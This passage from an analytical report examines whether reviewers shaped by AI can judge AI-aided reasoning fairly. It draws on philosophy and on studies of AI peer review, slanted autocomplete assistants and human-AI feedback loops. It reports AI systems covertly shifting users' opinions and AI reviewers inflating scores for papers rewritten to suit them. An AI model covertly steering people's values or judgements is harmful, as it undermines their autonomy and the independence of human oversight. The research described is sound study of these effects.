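At these conferences, authors and reviewers chose whether to use AI. Struggling authors and lenient reviewers may have been more likely to use it. The assisted dying trial avoids both problems by randomly assigning who gets AI help and which judges read which texts.

Random assignment shows that the aid caused the interaction but not how. If the aid improved the texts and also made its users harsher on weak arguments, aided judges would see a larger gain than unaided judges would, even if they liked AI features no better. The researchers can investigate this by comparing aided and unaided texts that the ethicists scored equally. If aided judges still favour the aided texts, harshness towards weak arguments is a less likely explanation.

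The conference ICML has already assigned some reviewers' rules on AI use at random, which its *LLM Policy* allows so that the organisers can detect systematic differences in scores and compensate for them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2026. One group could not use AI at all, while the other could use it to understand papers and polish reviews but not to evaluate the work. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

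This suggests that the leniency in the earlier data came more from who chose to use AI than from its effect on their judgement. But many reviewers who were told not to use AI used it anyway. An AI-text detector classed 48% of a sample of reviews from the group without permission as human-written, against 35% from the group with permission. If AI use differed by only 13 percentage points between the groups, a half-point rise in each user's scores would shift the group average by only 0.065, which is within the confidence interval. In an anonymous survey after the reviewing, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of those with permission reported using AI. With a gap that large, the experiment would easily have detected a half-point effect. Kim and colleagues did not randomise authors' use of AI, so their experiment can't show whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers.

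### Trained writers and general readers

Judges with different training can also differ in which works they prefer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

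The trained writers strongly preferred the writing in the human passages, choosing the AI passage only about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13). The general readers preferred the writing in the AI passages, choosing them about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82). A gap of that size would almost never arise by chance (p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), and no change of scale could remove it, because the two groups had opposite preferences.

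The reasons readers gave suggest that they were looking for different things. In a companion study with 131 general readers, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that these readers tended to mention flow, organisation and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and technique. Marco and colleagues found a similar division across five other collections of stories. They grouped readers by what each seemed to reward, without using any information about who the readers were, and got one cluster of mostly general readers and another of mostly experts.

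In the model's terms, the trained writers had a negative g. They were less likely to choose a passage the more AI-like a detection program rated it, partly because such passages contained more clichés. The general readers showed no such aversion. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of individual authors, which reduced the share of its passages that the detector flagged from 97% to 3%. The trained writers now chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The gap between the groups fell from about 30 percentage points to 12, as expected if the interaction depends on how many AI features the text has.

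The trained writers were judging one another's work, just as aided volunteers would be. They favoured it heavily at first, most likely because they had learned from similar teachers what good prose looks like. Chakrabarty and colleagues sorted readers by training, not by AI use, so exposure to AI prose may explain some of the gap between trained writers and general readers, for instance if the general readers were more used to it. Marco and colleagues also say they could not account for the influence of earlier exposure to AI writing.

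A little instruction in logical reasoning may be enough to change how people compare arguments. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. People without such instruction gave the human text 4.20 and the AI text 3.56, a gap of 0.64. Those with instruction gave them 3.78 and 3.46, a gap of 0.32. The gap was smaller because the instructed group rated the human text lower, while the two groups' ratings of the AI text were almost the same. The study used only one pair of texts, so the result may reflect peculiarities of those two. At least 90% of each group also correctly identified the AI text.

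In the assisted dying trial, random assignment should give the two groups similar amounts of earlier training. But the aid may train people to look for missing premises or consider objections, and a good human teacher might have changed how they score texts in the same way. To test this, the researchers could add 200 volunteers who take a three-month reasoning course taught by people, without AI. If these volunteers see the same gain in the aided texts as the aided judges do, the interaction probably reflects training in argument. If they score the texts as the unaided judges do, it more likely reflects something particular to the aid.

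## Who is right when aided and unaided reviewers disagree

Suppose the interaction in the assisted dying trial comes almost entirely from one argument, made in some of the texts, that a legal option can burden even a patient who never takes it. Once she can ask to die, her family may wonder why she doesn't, and she may feel she has to justify staying alive. Aided judges give the texts with this argument an average score of 7. Unaided judges give them an average of 5, the same as they give similar texts without it.

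The aid raised this argument often during the three months. The scores would look the same whether this taught its users to see a real difficulty that other people miss or only made them fond of a familiar argument.

### The case for the aided judges

The aided judges can point out that they have reasoned about assisted dying both with and without the aid, while the unaided judges have reasoned only without it. John Stuart Mill used a test of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1863) to decide which of two pleasures is better. He chose the one that "all or almost all who have experience of both" decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If the people who have experienced both disagree, the majority of them decides, and the preferences of people who know only one don't count.

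Mill's test was for comparing pleasures, not arguments, and it has a problem even there. The judges must be equally capable of appreciating both options, and Mill knew that people can lose this capacity. He accepted that many people start out with a youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and become lazy and selfish. He thought they had lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures, often through lack of use, before they settled for the lower ones, so their choice did not count against the higher ones.

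Something similar could happen to an aided volunteer. After three months of balanced lists, she may no longer respond to a text that argues from a single death the writer witnessed. She has known both ways of reasoning but can now appreciate only one, so she fails Mill's test. The researchers can check for this by looking at how aided judges rank the personal texts among themselves. Judges who separate the strong texts from the weak ones about as well as unaided judges do can probably still appreciate this kind of reasoning, while those who give every personal text a 4 have probably lost that ability.

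The ideal judge would know from experience what the AI offers but have preferences it hasn't changed. No such judge exists, because people get that experience only by using the AI, and they can't then undo its effects on their preferences.

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) defines the standard as the joint verdict of "true judges", who need more than experience. They must also have good sense, a delicate taste that picks up small qualities, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Three months of arguing with an AI might well give the volunteers practice and a more delicate taste. It does less to widen their comparisons, because Hume wanted critics who had weighed works admired in different ages and nations, and the volunteers have mostly seen what one system produced. The dispute is about whether they are free from prejudice.

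Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to show how a judge might prove that they have a finer palate. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume says their palates would have been just as good without the key, but they would have found it harder to convince anyone.

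Nothing can settle a dispute about an essay the way the key in the barrel settled one about wine in Hume's story, but Hume offers another test. You show the doubter a general principle, illustrate it with examples he already accepts, and then show that it also covers the case where he noticed nothing. An aided judge could ask an unaided one whether a firm's offer of voluntary redundancy might burden an older employee who wants to stay, because colleagues now wonder why she hasn't left. If the unaided judge agrees, she has her own reason to take the similar argument about patients seriously. If she then raises her scores, the aided judges had probably noticed a real strength in the essays. If the aided judges can defend the argument only by saying that good essays include it, they probably just like it.

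Some disagreements have no right answer. Hume thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. A preference for personal essays over balanced surveys may also be neither right nor wrong. But whether a legal option puts pressure on patients depends partly on what happens to them, so one group of reviewers can be wrong about it.

Agreement among the aided judges does not show that they are right either. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) discusses the philosopher Jerrold Levinson's worry that people who approach Hume's ideal will end up with the same preferences. If Levinson is right, aided judges might agree because their judgment has improved or because they copied the same source.

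### The case for the unaided judges

The unaided judges can reply that the aided judges are using the disputed standard to decide who judges better. The philosopher David Christensen defends a principle, called Independence, that forbids this. Under this principle, you should set aside the reasoning behind your own view when you assess someone who disagrees with you. In his best-known example, two friends calculate their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither can use their own answer as evidence that the other made a mistake.

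An aided judge breaks the rule if she distrusts the unaided judges because they missed the argument about burdened patients. She needs some other reason, such as signs that they read carelessly. Random assignment makes such a reason hard to find, because the two groups should be alike apart from the AI's help.

But the rule also applies to the unaided judges. They can't dismiss the aided judges for accepting a bad argument, and would need separate evidence that this aid distorts judgement. Without that evidence, Independence favours neither group, and each should move some way towards the other, perhaps to a score of 6. Critics of the principle object that this is unfair to whoever reasoned well. If the argument about burdened patients is a good one, the aided judges have to give it less weight merely because other people didn't find it convincing.

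The philosopher William Alston used the term "epistemic circularity" for defending a source of belief by relying on that same source. For example, we check our eyesight by looking again or by asking other people, and we need our senses to hear their answers. Alston argued that beliefs reached this way can still be justified if our senses are reliable. But the method will not persuade anyone who doubts the senses, and a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball the same way, by consulting it.

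Aided judges who vouch for the AI by standards they learned from it are in a similar position, but with less excuse. Nobody can check the senses as a whole without using them, whereas people reasoned about death without AI for thousands of years. Researchers can ask people who still reason about it that way, as long as there are some.

None of this makes the unaided judges right. Their independence from the aid makes their scores useful evidence about its influence, but judges who have never seen an argument can't take it into account. I would not take their 5 as the true score any more than the aided judges' 7.

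### Can contaminated reviewers vindicate the aid?

Now suppose that the twelve ethicists also score the texts and side with the aided judges, but have themselves used similar AI systems for years. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The ethicists prefer the aided texts because of a standard they hold.
2. They hold that standard because of AI.
3. People who hold a standard because of AI would hold it whether or not it was sound.
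4. If people would hold a standard whether or not it was sound, the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is sound.
5. So the ethicists' preference is no evidence that the aid improved the volunteers' reasoning.

The ethicists probably prefer the aided texts for more than one reason. The aided texts may also contain fewer factual errors, and ethicists objected to factual errors long before chatbots existed. If the aided texts lead by 1.2 points and AI-derived standards account for 1.0 of that, the argument doesn't apply to the other 0.2.

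Heavy use of AI does not prove that a particular standard came from it. An ethicist who uses AI heavily may have learned from a colleague in the 1990s to worry about burdened patients. She would hold that standard if AI had never existed, so it is not contaminated, even if some of her other standards are.

The weakest step is the claim that people would hold an AI-derived standard whether or not it was sound, because it assumes they absorb everything they learn from AI without testing it. A child learns long division from a teacher, but she could discover that the method gave wrong answers by multiplying back. An ethicist who has tried the argument about burdened patients on other cases, and looked for objections, has done something a little like that. But if she came to admire closing hedges by reading thousands of them, she would have admired them even if they were a bad habit. So the claim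 can be true of one of her standards and false of another.

It would also be circular, in Alston's sense, to defend the aid by saying that its developers trained it on good reasoning, so it would not have passed on an unsound standard. That may be true, but it assumes that the AI is a good guide to reasoning, which is what the ethicists were supposed to find out.

The step from "they would hold it anyway" to "no evidence" is correct. If an ethicist has a 90% chance of adopting the standard whether or not it is sound, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her adopting it is no evidence for or against the standard.

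So the sceptic's objection holds for ethicists who adopted a standard without examining it, but not for those who would probably have rejected a bad one. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a related point about testimony. She disputes the common view that ten people who believe something because the same person told them count as only one witness. She argues that listeners can depend on a source in different ways. Some compare what they hear with what they already know and watch for signs that the speaker is unreliable, and their agreement can add evidence even though the belief came from someone else.

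Suppose an ethicist of this careful kind adopts 80% of the sound standards she meets and 40% of the unsound ones. When she adopts a standard, the odds that it is sound double. If three such ethicists all adopt it, the odds are multiplied by eight if they make their mistakes independently, but only by two if they always accept and reject the same standards. Ethicists with similar training will fall somewhere in between.

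### Schooling, print and religion

Every judge got her standards from somewhere. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. If this kind of influence disqualified a judge, no judges would be left, and it seems unfair to apply a stricter rule to AI's influence than to a university's.

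The objection is right that influence alone doesn't disqualify anyone. But a school's graduates were never good evidence that its teaching was sound, nor were priests good evidence that their church's was, so people relied on outsiders to judge. Hume did this to show how religious zeal had affected two French tragedies, contrasting the applause in Paris with the reception the same lines would get in London. He needed outsiders to check his own judgment too, because the same essay asks critics to give up their prejudices and calls the Quran a "wild and absurd performance".

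AI could leave us with fewer outsiders. Hume trusted foreigners and later generations to see through a bad poet whom authority or prejudice had made fashionable, but they can do so only if they don't share the fashion. Schools and churches differed between countries and often quarrelled. If readers in London, Paris and Lagos all learn what a good argument looks like from the same few AI systems, a foreigner's opinion is less useful as an independent check.

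A shared source of error also limits how much a larger panel can improve accuracy. If each ethicist is typically 2 points off and half the variance of their errors comes from a shared source, the average of all twelve is typically about 1.5 points off, compared with 0.6 if their errors had nothing in common. Adding more ethicists could not reduce this error below 1.4 points.

Speed matters because when a standard takes two generations to spread, older judges who still hold the previous one can say what the new one gets wrong, and everyone has time to see how the pupils who learned it turn out. A standard that spreads in two or three years may influence the older judges before they have raised those objections.

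A reader can ask an AI, but not a textbook or a catechism, for the best case against what it has just said. People who regularly did so might examine their standards more than earlier generations did. AI systems from different companies could also disagree, as rival schools do. The objection therefore has some force, but its strength depends on how people use AI and how much the systems differ.

### Which changes of standard are acceptable

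A judge can acquire a standard from an AI in better and worse ways. One of several proposals for telling them apart is to ask whether the judge endorses the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems in practice, classifies a change in someone's values as a distortion if the person does not endorse it or it conflicts with their "authentic values". It adds that people also refine their values appropriately, through reflection and dialogue.

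Endorsement is a poor test for the volunteers, because the aid may have changed the standards by which they endorse things. Philosophers discussed this problem before AI. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, recalls Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. If her higher-order wishes decide what is truly hers, then her wish to obey counts as her own and her reluctance does not. Friedman argues that the reluctance may be the more autonomous of the two.

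Colburn looks instead at how the preference arose. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. On Colburn's account, this change is bad because the fox is necessarily unaware of its explanation. He could hardly go on calling the grapes sour while admitting that he does so only because they are out of reach. It isn't enough that the change happens without the fox noticing, since getting hungry does too, and nobody thinks hunger threatens our autonomy.

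One test is to tell an aided judge that she rewards closing hedges because her AI wrote thousands of them, and see whether she still wants to reward them. If she loses the preference, it probably depended on her not knowing where it came from. If she keeps it, she may have a good reason for it, or she may just be used to it.

The researchers can also ask the judge for her reasons. If she can explain why burdened patients matter, and can answer an objection she has not heard before, she has more than a preference. But an AI that gives her a preference can also give her a fluent defence of it, so the researchers should raise the objection when she can't consult the AI. They could also ask about a case the AI never discussed, such as payment for kidneys, where an offer might put pressure on people who would rather not receive it.

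A person should also be free to reverse the change. This raises what Lang (2025) calls the Anchoring Problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* An AI adviser that tries to help someone live by their own values must choose between the values they started with and the ones they have now. If it keeps to the old values, it treats all growth as error, but if it follows the new ones, it may endorse changes it caused. Researchers must likewise choose between a volunteer's January standards and her April ones.

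Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser would point out where the user's behaviour does not fit their stated values, ask whether they are changing their mind or giving in to temptation, and require a strong justification before accepting a radical change. This would help the users who push back. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, a reply to a critic, Lang (2025) reports Queloz's objection that such advisers could be used to manipulate people "under conditions of unequal power". The objection seems serious for the trial, because the same system would choose the questions and shape the user's idea of a good answer.

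To judge the evidence, it is most useful to ask whether the volunteers would have adopted the opposite standard from an opposite aid. If volunteers learned to prize balance from one aid and commitment from another, equally readily, their new standards would reflect which aid they got and nothing about good reasoning. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning opposed aids, without relying on anyone's account of their own thinking. The result applies only to groups, however, since no volunteer can start afresh with the other aid. A standard that fails this test may still be sound, because people can also adopt sound standards uncritically.

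### The dispute over inauthentic value shifts

Those criteria are used for two purposes: to protect people from changes that are not really theirs, and to decide whether their judgement is good evidence. A recent dispute concerns the first purpose. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that professionals who work with AI can take on its values without noticing, citing experiments in which a biased system swayed people who mostly did not notice the bias. They call such shifts inauthentic, because a person can judge whether a new value fits her central commitments only if she could, at least in principle, become aware that she has acquired it.

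Buijsman and colleagues consider a change in values worse than the loss of a skill, because people may recover a lost skill once the AI is gone but may not notice that their values have changed, and may resist changing them back. They expect the risk to be greatest for people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies, because AI systems tend to reflect American values.

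In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) answer two objections that Aboodi raised in a commentary. The first is that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation but are not a separate problem. The second is that only WEIRD cultures worry about authenticity and autonomy, so the concern is exported from the West. Buijsman and colleagues maintain that alienation from one's own identity is a problem beyond manipulation, and that designers of AI systems have to take it into account.

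Aboodi's point about manipulation is somewhat plausible as a claim about harm. People's tastes change throughout their lives without their noticing, and usually nobody has wronged them. The earlier paper also made the objection easier to raise by describing the slow erosion of someone's values as an especially worrying type of manipulation.

For the assisted dying trial, though, it makes no difference whether anyone intended the change. An ethicist who came to favor hedging by accident is as poor a judge of its value as one whom a company set out to persuade. The evidential problem also doesn't depend on a Western ideal of autonomy. A community that values tradition more than autonomy still needs judges who can tell whether an argument is good or just familiar.

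## How reviewers absorb an AI system's standards

An ethicist can pick up an AI system's standards in several ways. She may use the system during the review, or have used it for years beforehand. She may learn its habits from colleagues and students who use it, or apply a scoring guide drafted with its help. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and researchers have seldom measured reviewers' standards directly.

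### Using AI during the review

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can check them for AI-generated text. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as written entirely by AI and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector and has an interest in the result, but when Emi tested it on reviews from 2022, it classed no fully human review as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for whatever they posted.

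*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined what about 18,000 of these reviews praised and criticised. Half were human and half AI-generated, and every paper in the sample had received one of each. GPT-4o sorted the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories, some of which appeared much more often in one kind of review than in the other.

| Criterion | More common in | By how much |
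|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a weakness | Human reviews | 58% |
| Clarity, as a strength | Human reviews | 32% |
| Relevance of the research | Human reviews | 32% |
| Scalability | AI-generated reviews | 84% |
| Reproducibility | AI-generated reviews | 136% |

These differences are relative, and the underlying percentages can be small. About 17% of human reviews praised a paper's clarity, compared with roughly 12 or 13% of AI-generated ones.

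The AI-generated reviews also gave higher scores. The study's abstract reports a gap of a full point, but its results list averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports nearly the same averages from Pangram's own analysis. Emi argues that if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions, the scores would have been equal, so they must have let AI judge the papers too. But lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI, and comparing reviews of the same papers can't rule that out.

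None of this shows that anyone's standards changed. A reviewer who submits an AI's review may have the same idea of a good paper as before and not have applied it. But the panel's result can shift even if no ethicist's standards do. Suppose an AI produces 21% of the ethicists' 1,200 scores, spread evenly over the aided and unaided texts. If it scores every text half a point higher than the ethicists would, the difference between the two groups stays the same. If it gives only the aided texts an extra point, the gain the panel sees rises by 0.21 points.

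AI scores also seem to measure something a little different from human ones. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked how well each predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR papers with at least one human and one AI review. If you pick an accepted and a rejected paper at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time, but the higher average AI score only 71% of the time. This may be partly because most papers have more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is steadier. The people who decided on acceptance had also seen the scores, so their decisions are not an independent measure of quality.

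In a simulation, Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 papers. A stock question beginning "how does the method handle" appeared in reviews by Anthropic's Claude for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. They also had an AI rewrite papers using an earlier AI review as a guide, without improving the science, and AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher. A person who reads many such reviews might come to expect every paper to answer the stock questions, but Baumann and colleagues did not study the reviews' readers.

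The best evidence that limited AI help has little effect on scores comes from the randomised experiment at ICML. Kim and colleagues assigned reviewers to different rules on AI use. They also took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted some AI use and moved a random 1,686 of them to reviewers who could not use AI. The moved papers scored 3.31 on average and 27.0% were accepted, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for the others. Reviews were about 7% longer where the rules allowed AI. The senior reviewers who oversaw the process rated these reviews very slightly better, and length explained about half of the difference.

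But even the looser rules allowed only limited help, and average scores can hide a change in criteria. A reviewer who starts giving one more point for reproducibility and one fewer for clarity will favour different papers, while their average score stays about the same.

### Earlier use

A reviewer who stops using the AI before she starts reading may still judge differently because of it. The closest large experiments concern opinions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), 2,582 people wrote short essays on public questions. Some used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. As they typed, the tool suggested about 24 words at a time, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

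In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another wrote with the autocomplete, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group finished almost half a point closer to the AI's position than the group who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of the autocomplete group who accepted none of the suggested words, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, a news report on the study (Dolan, 2026).

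In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before they wrote, to measure how each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People with the autocomplete again moved towards its position, while those without it did not move.

Most people did not notice the slant or its effect on them. Roughly three-quarters of those who used the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped," senior researcher Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

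If influence can outlast a warning, telling a reviewer that her liking for closing hedges came from an AI may be a poor test of that liking. But the warnings in the experiment were general, and telling someone exactly which preference she acquired, and how, might work better.

The experiments are limited evidence about reviewers. The researchers slanted the AI on purpose, and they measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they can't say how long the change lasted. They also didn't set out to explain the change, though Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or just have the AI's points freshest in mind. Above all, the surveys asked whether the death penalty should be legal, not what makes an essay about it good. An ethicist could change her mind about the death penalty and still mark essays as she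 did before.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an AI assistant might shape a person's standards. People in the study who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered. An ethicist who always begins with an AI's list of considerations might examine each one carefully and still come to believe that a complete essay covers that list. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, so this remains a guess about how the influence works.

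Abdulhai and colleagues observed hedging similar to that of the aided volunteers. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as the people who had written alone.

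The heavy users may have lowered their standards or cared little about an essay written for a paid study. They also chose to rely on the AI, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. And a neutral essay reflects what the AI wrote, which may not be what its user believes.

### When the judgement itself moves

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to measuring a standard. Their experiments included 1,401 people in total. In one, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. The researchers made exactly half of the groups more sad, so they had a correct answer to compare the responses with.

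Fifty people judged groups of faces and answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI on those answers, and it exaggerated the slight bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they answered, saw the AI's answer and could switch. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time.

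Working with the AI changed the answers people gave on each trial before they saw the AI's answer. Without the AI, these participants had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They had not yet seen the AI's answer about the faces in front of them, so they must have carried something over from the earlier ones. In effect, they had come to need less sadness in a group of faces before calling it sad.

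When the partners were human, the bias did not grow. Those partners were less biased than the AI, which may be part of the reason. But people also absorbed less of the bias when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a human's, so their beliefs about the source mattered too. Glickman and Sharot also report that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgements.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested whether an AI's influence lasts after people stop using it. In a simulated medical task, participants classified images of tissue samples with recommendations from a fictitious, biased AI. When some of them then did the task without help, they repeated the AI's errors. An ethicist who stops using AI on the day the review begins is in a similar position, although she has had years of exposure and no correct answers to learn from.

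The results for sad faces may not apply to reviews of essays on assisted dying. People judged the faces in an instant and had little else to guide them, whereas an ethicist has training, time to think and reasons she can state. These might keep her from absorbing an AI's standard, or they might only help her defend one she has already absorbed without noticing.

### Contact with other people

Some reviewers hardly use AI but spend their days among people who do. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied unscripted speech to see whether AI's vocabulary has spread beyond text written with AI. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. They counted words that AI systems are known to overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate".

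Of the 34 words on the list, 20 occurred, and together these became about 23% more frequent. A comparison set of synonyms rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer.

Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, and it may not be people copying AI. The verb "align" was one of the words that rose significantly, but people use it when they discuss whether AI systems share human goals, a subject that science podcasts had more reason to cover after 2022. Lex Fridman's podcast also supplied a larger share of the words, rising from about a fifth in the earlier period to nearly a third in the later one, so his and his guests' speech habits counted for more. Even if AI did cause the rise, a person can start to say "surpass" without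 changing her mind about what makes an argument good.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical trial that came closer to testing a professional's standards. The trial involved 179 doctors at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. The researchers chose 117 of the doctors at random and, for a month in 2025, offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with them. They did not offer it to patients of the other 62 doctors.

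The chatbot attached warnings to 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Doctors then prescribed medication to fewer of the patients who had received the offer (down 4.6 percentage points from about 87%) and ordered tests for more of them (up 2.7 points from about 23%).

Chen and colleagues found no sign that doctors applied the chatbot's caution about medicines to their other patients, as they should have if they had absorbed it. Patients without the chatbot got much the same treatment whether or not their doctor was also seeing patients who had it, and once the month was over, the two groups of doctors practised alike. The effect on patients offered the chatbot was also concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. Those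 doctors may have been accommodating the patient in front of them without changing their view of good medicine.

This is the best evidence against the idea that professionals pick up an AI's standards from the people they deal with, but the doctors' exposure was slight. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, which comes to 998 visits, or between eight and nine per doctor over the month. The average consultation took about nine minutes. A lecturer could encounter more AI-influenced reasoning in one batch of student essays.

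The trial could also have missed a small spillover. It compared about 5,800 visits with about 6,000 others, so chance alone would typically move the difference in testing rates by about 0.8 percentage points. If doctors had carried over a quarter of the effect to their other patients, testing would have risen by about 0.7 points, which the trial probably could not have distinguished from chance.

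The chatbot may have had a more lasting influence on patients, who had dealt with it directly. Three to six months later, visits by those who had received the offer were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. That result was only marginally significant, and the drop in prescriptions had faded. But the testing result fits with the autocomplete experiments, where writing with an AI changed people more than reading its arguments did. For the panel, an ethicist's own use of AI is probably a better guide to her exposure than her colleagues' use, though the researchers should ask about both.

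### Criteria that somebody drafted with AI

An ethicist who has never used AI, and knows nobody who does, can still apply an AI's standards if the scoring guide contains them. Suppose a researcher asks an AI for a ten-point rubric for essays on assisted dying, and the rubric gives two points for covering opposing views and one for acknowledging uncertainty. If aided essays average 2.5 of those three points and unaided essays average 1.5, the aided group gains a one-point advantage from these two criteria alone.

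Averaging the twelve ethicists' scores would not remove this advantage, and asking them about their use of AI would not reveal it, because the researcher was the one exposed to the AI. The same could happen more slowly through a university's marking guidelines or an ethics course's model answers, which shape the expectations of people who never see the prompt.

None of the studies described here tested this route, so the case for it rests on reasoning, though there is a small real example. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to draw up the categories of strengths and weaknesses in the ICLR reviews and to sort reviews into them. An AI therefore helped decide what would count as a criterion in a study of how AI changes criteria. In their ICML survey, Kim and colleagues instead had a researcher draft the categories for written answers, used AI tools to help apply them, and checked the results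 themselves.

Researchers could test this route fairly cheaply. Several experienced teachers would write rubrics with AI and several others without it, and the rubrics would be assigned to ethicists at random. If AI-aided texts outscored unaided ones by a wider margin under the rubrics written with AI, the rubrics would have caused the difference, though those written with AI might still be better. Having several teachers in each group would guard against mistaking one teacher's preferences for the influence of AI.

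### Changed words, changed opinions and changed standards

These results concern changes in vocabulary, opinions and standards, and each can happen without the others. An ethicist might start to say "nuanced" and still mark down every hedge. She might come to support legalising assisted dying and still give a weak argument for it a 3. Or she might begin to reward closing hedges while her vocabulary and her view of assisted dying stayed the same. Only the change in standards would necessarily bias a blinded review, though a change of opinion also matters if she lets it affect her scores.

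There is strong evidence that people's wording changes when they write with AI, since the AI supplies many of the words. The evidence is moderate for unscripted speech, where the change is real but its cause is uncertain. Either way, vocabulary would be a poor test of whether an ethicist has absorbed an AI's standards.

There is strong evidence that a slanted AI assistant can change people's opinions in the short term. Two randomised experiments found that people moved towards the assistant's position, and the second compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. It is much less clear whether the change lasts, or whether an assistant that nobody has deliberately slanted has the same effect.

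The evidence that using AI changes people's standards of judgement is weak. Glickman and Sharot showed that people's own first answers can drift towards an AI's, but they studied quick judgements of faces. Ibrahim and colleagues inferred a higher standard for human company from a small drop in satisfaction. The ICLR reviews contain different criteria because an AI wrote them, and the doctors in Sichuan did not detectably change how they treated other patients. To show that AI use changes a reviewer's standards, researchers would need to assign it at random for some months and have the same people score the same essays, without AI, before and after, which none of these studies did.

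## What a passed check means once every reviewer has absorbed the standards

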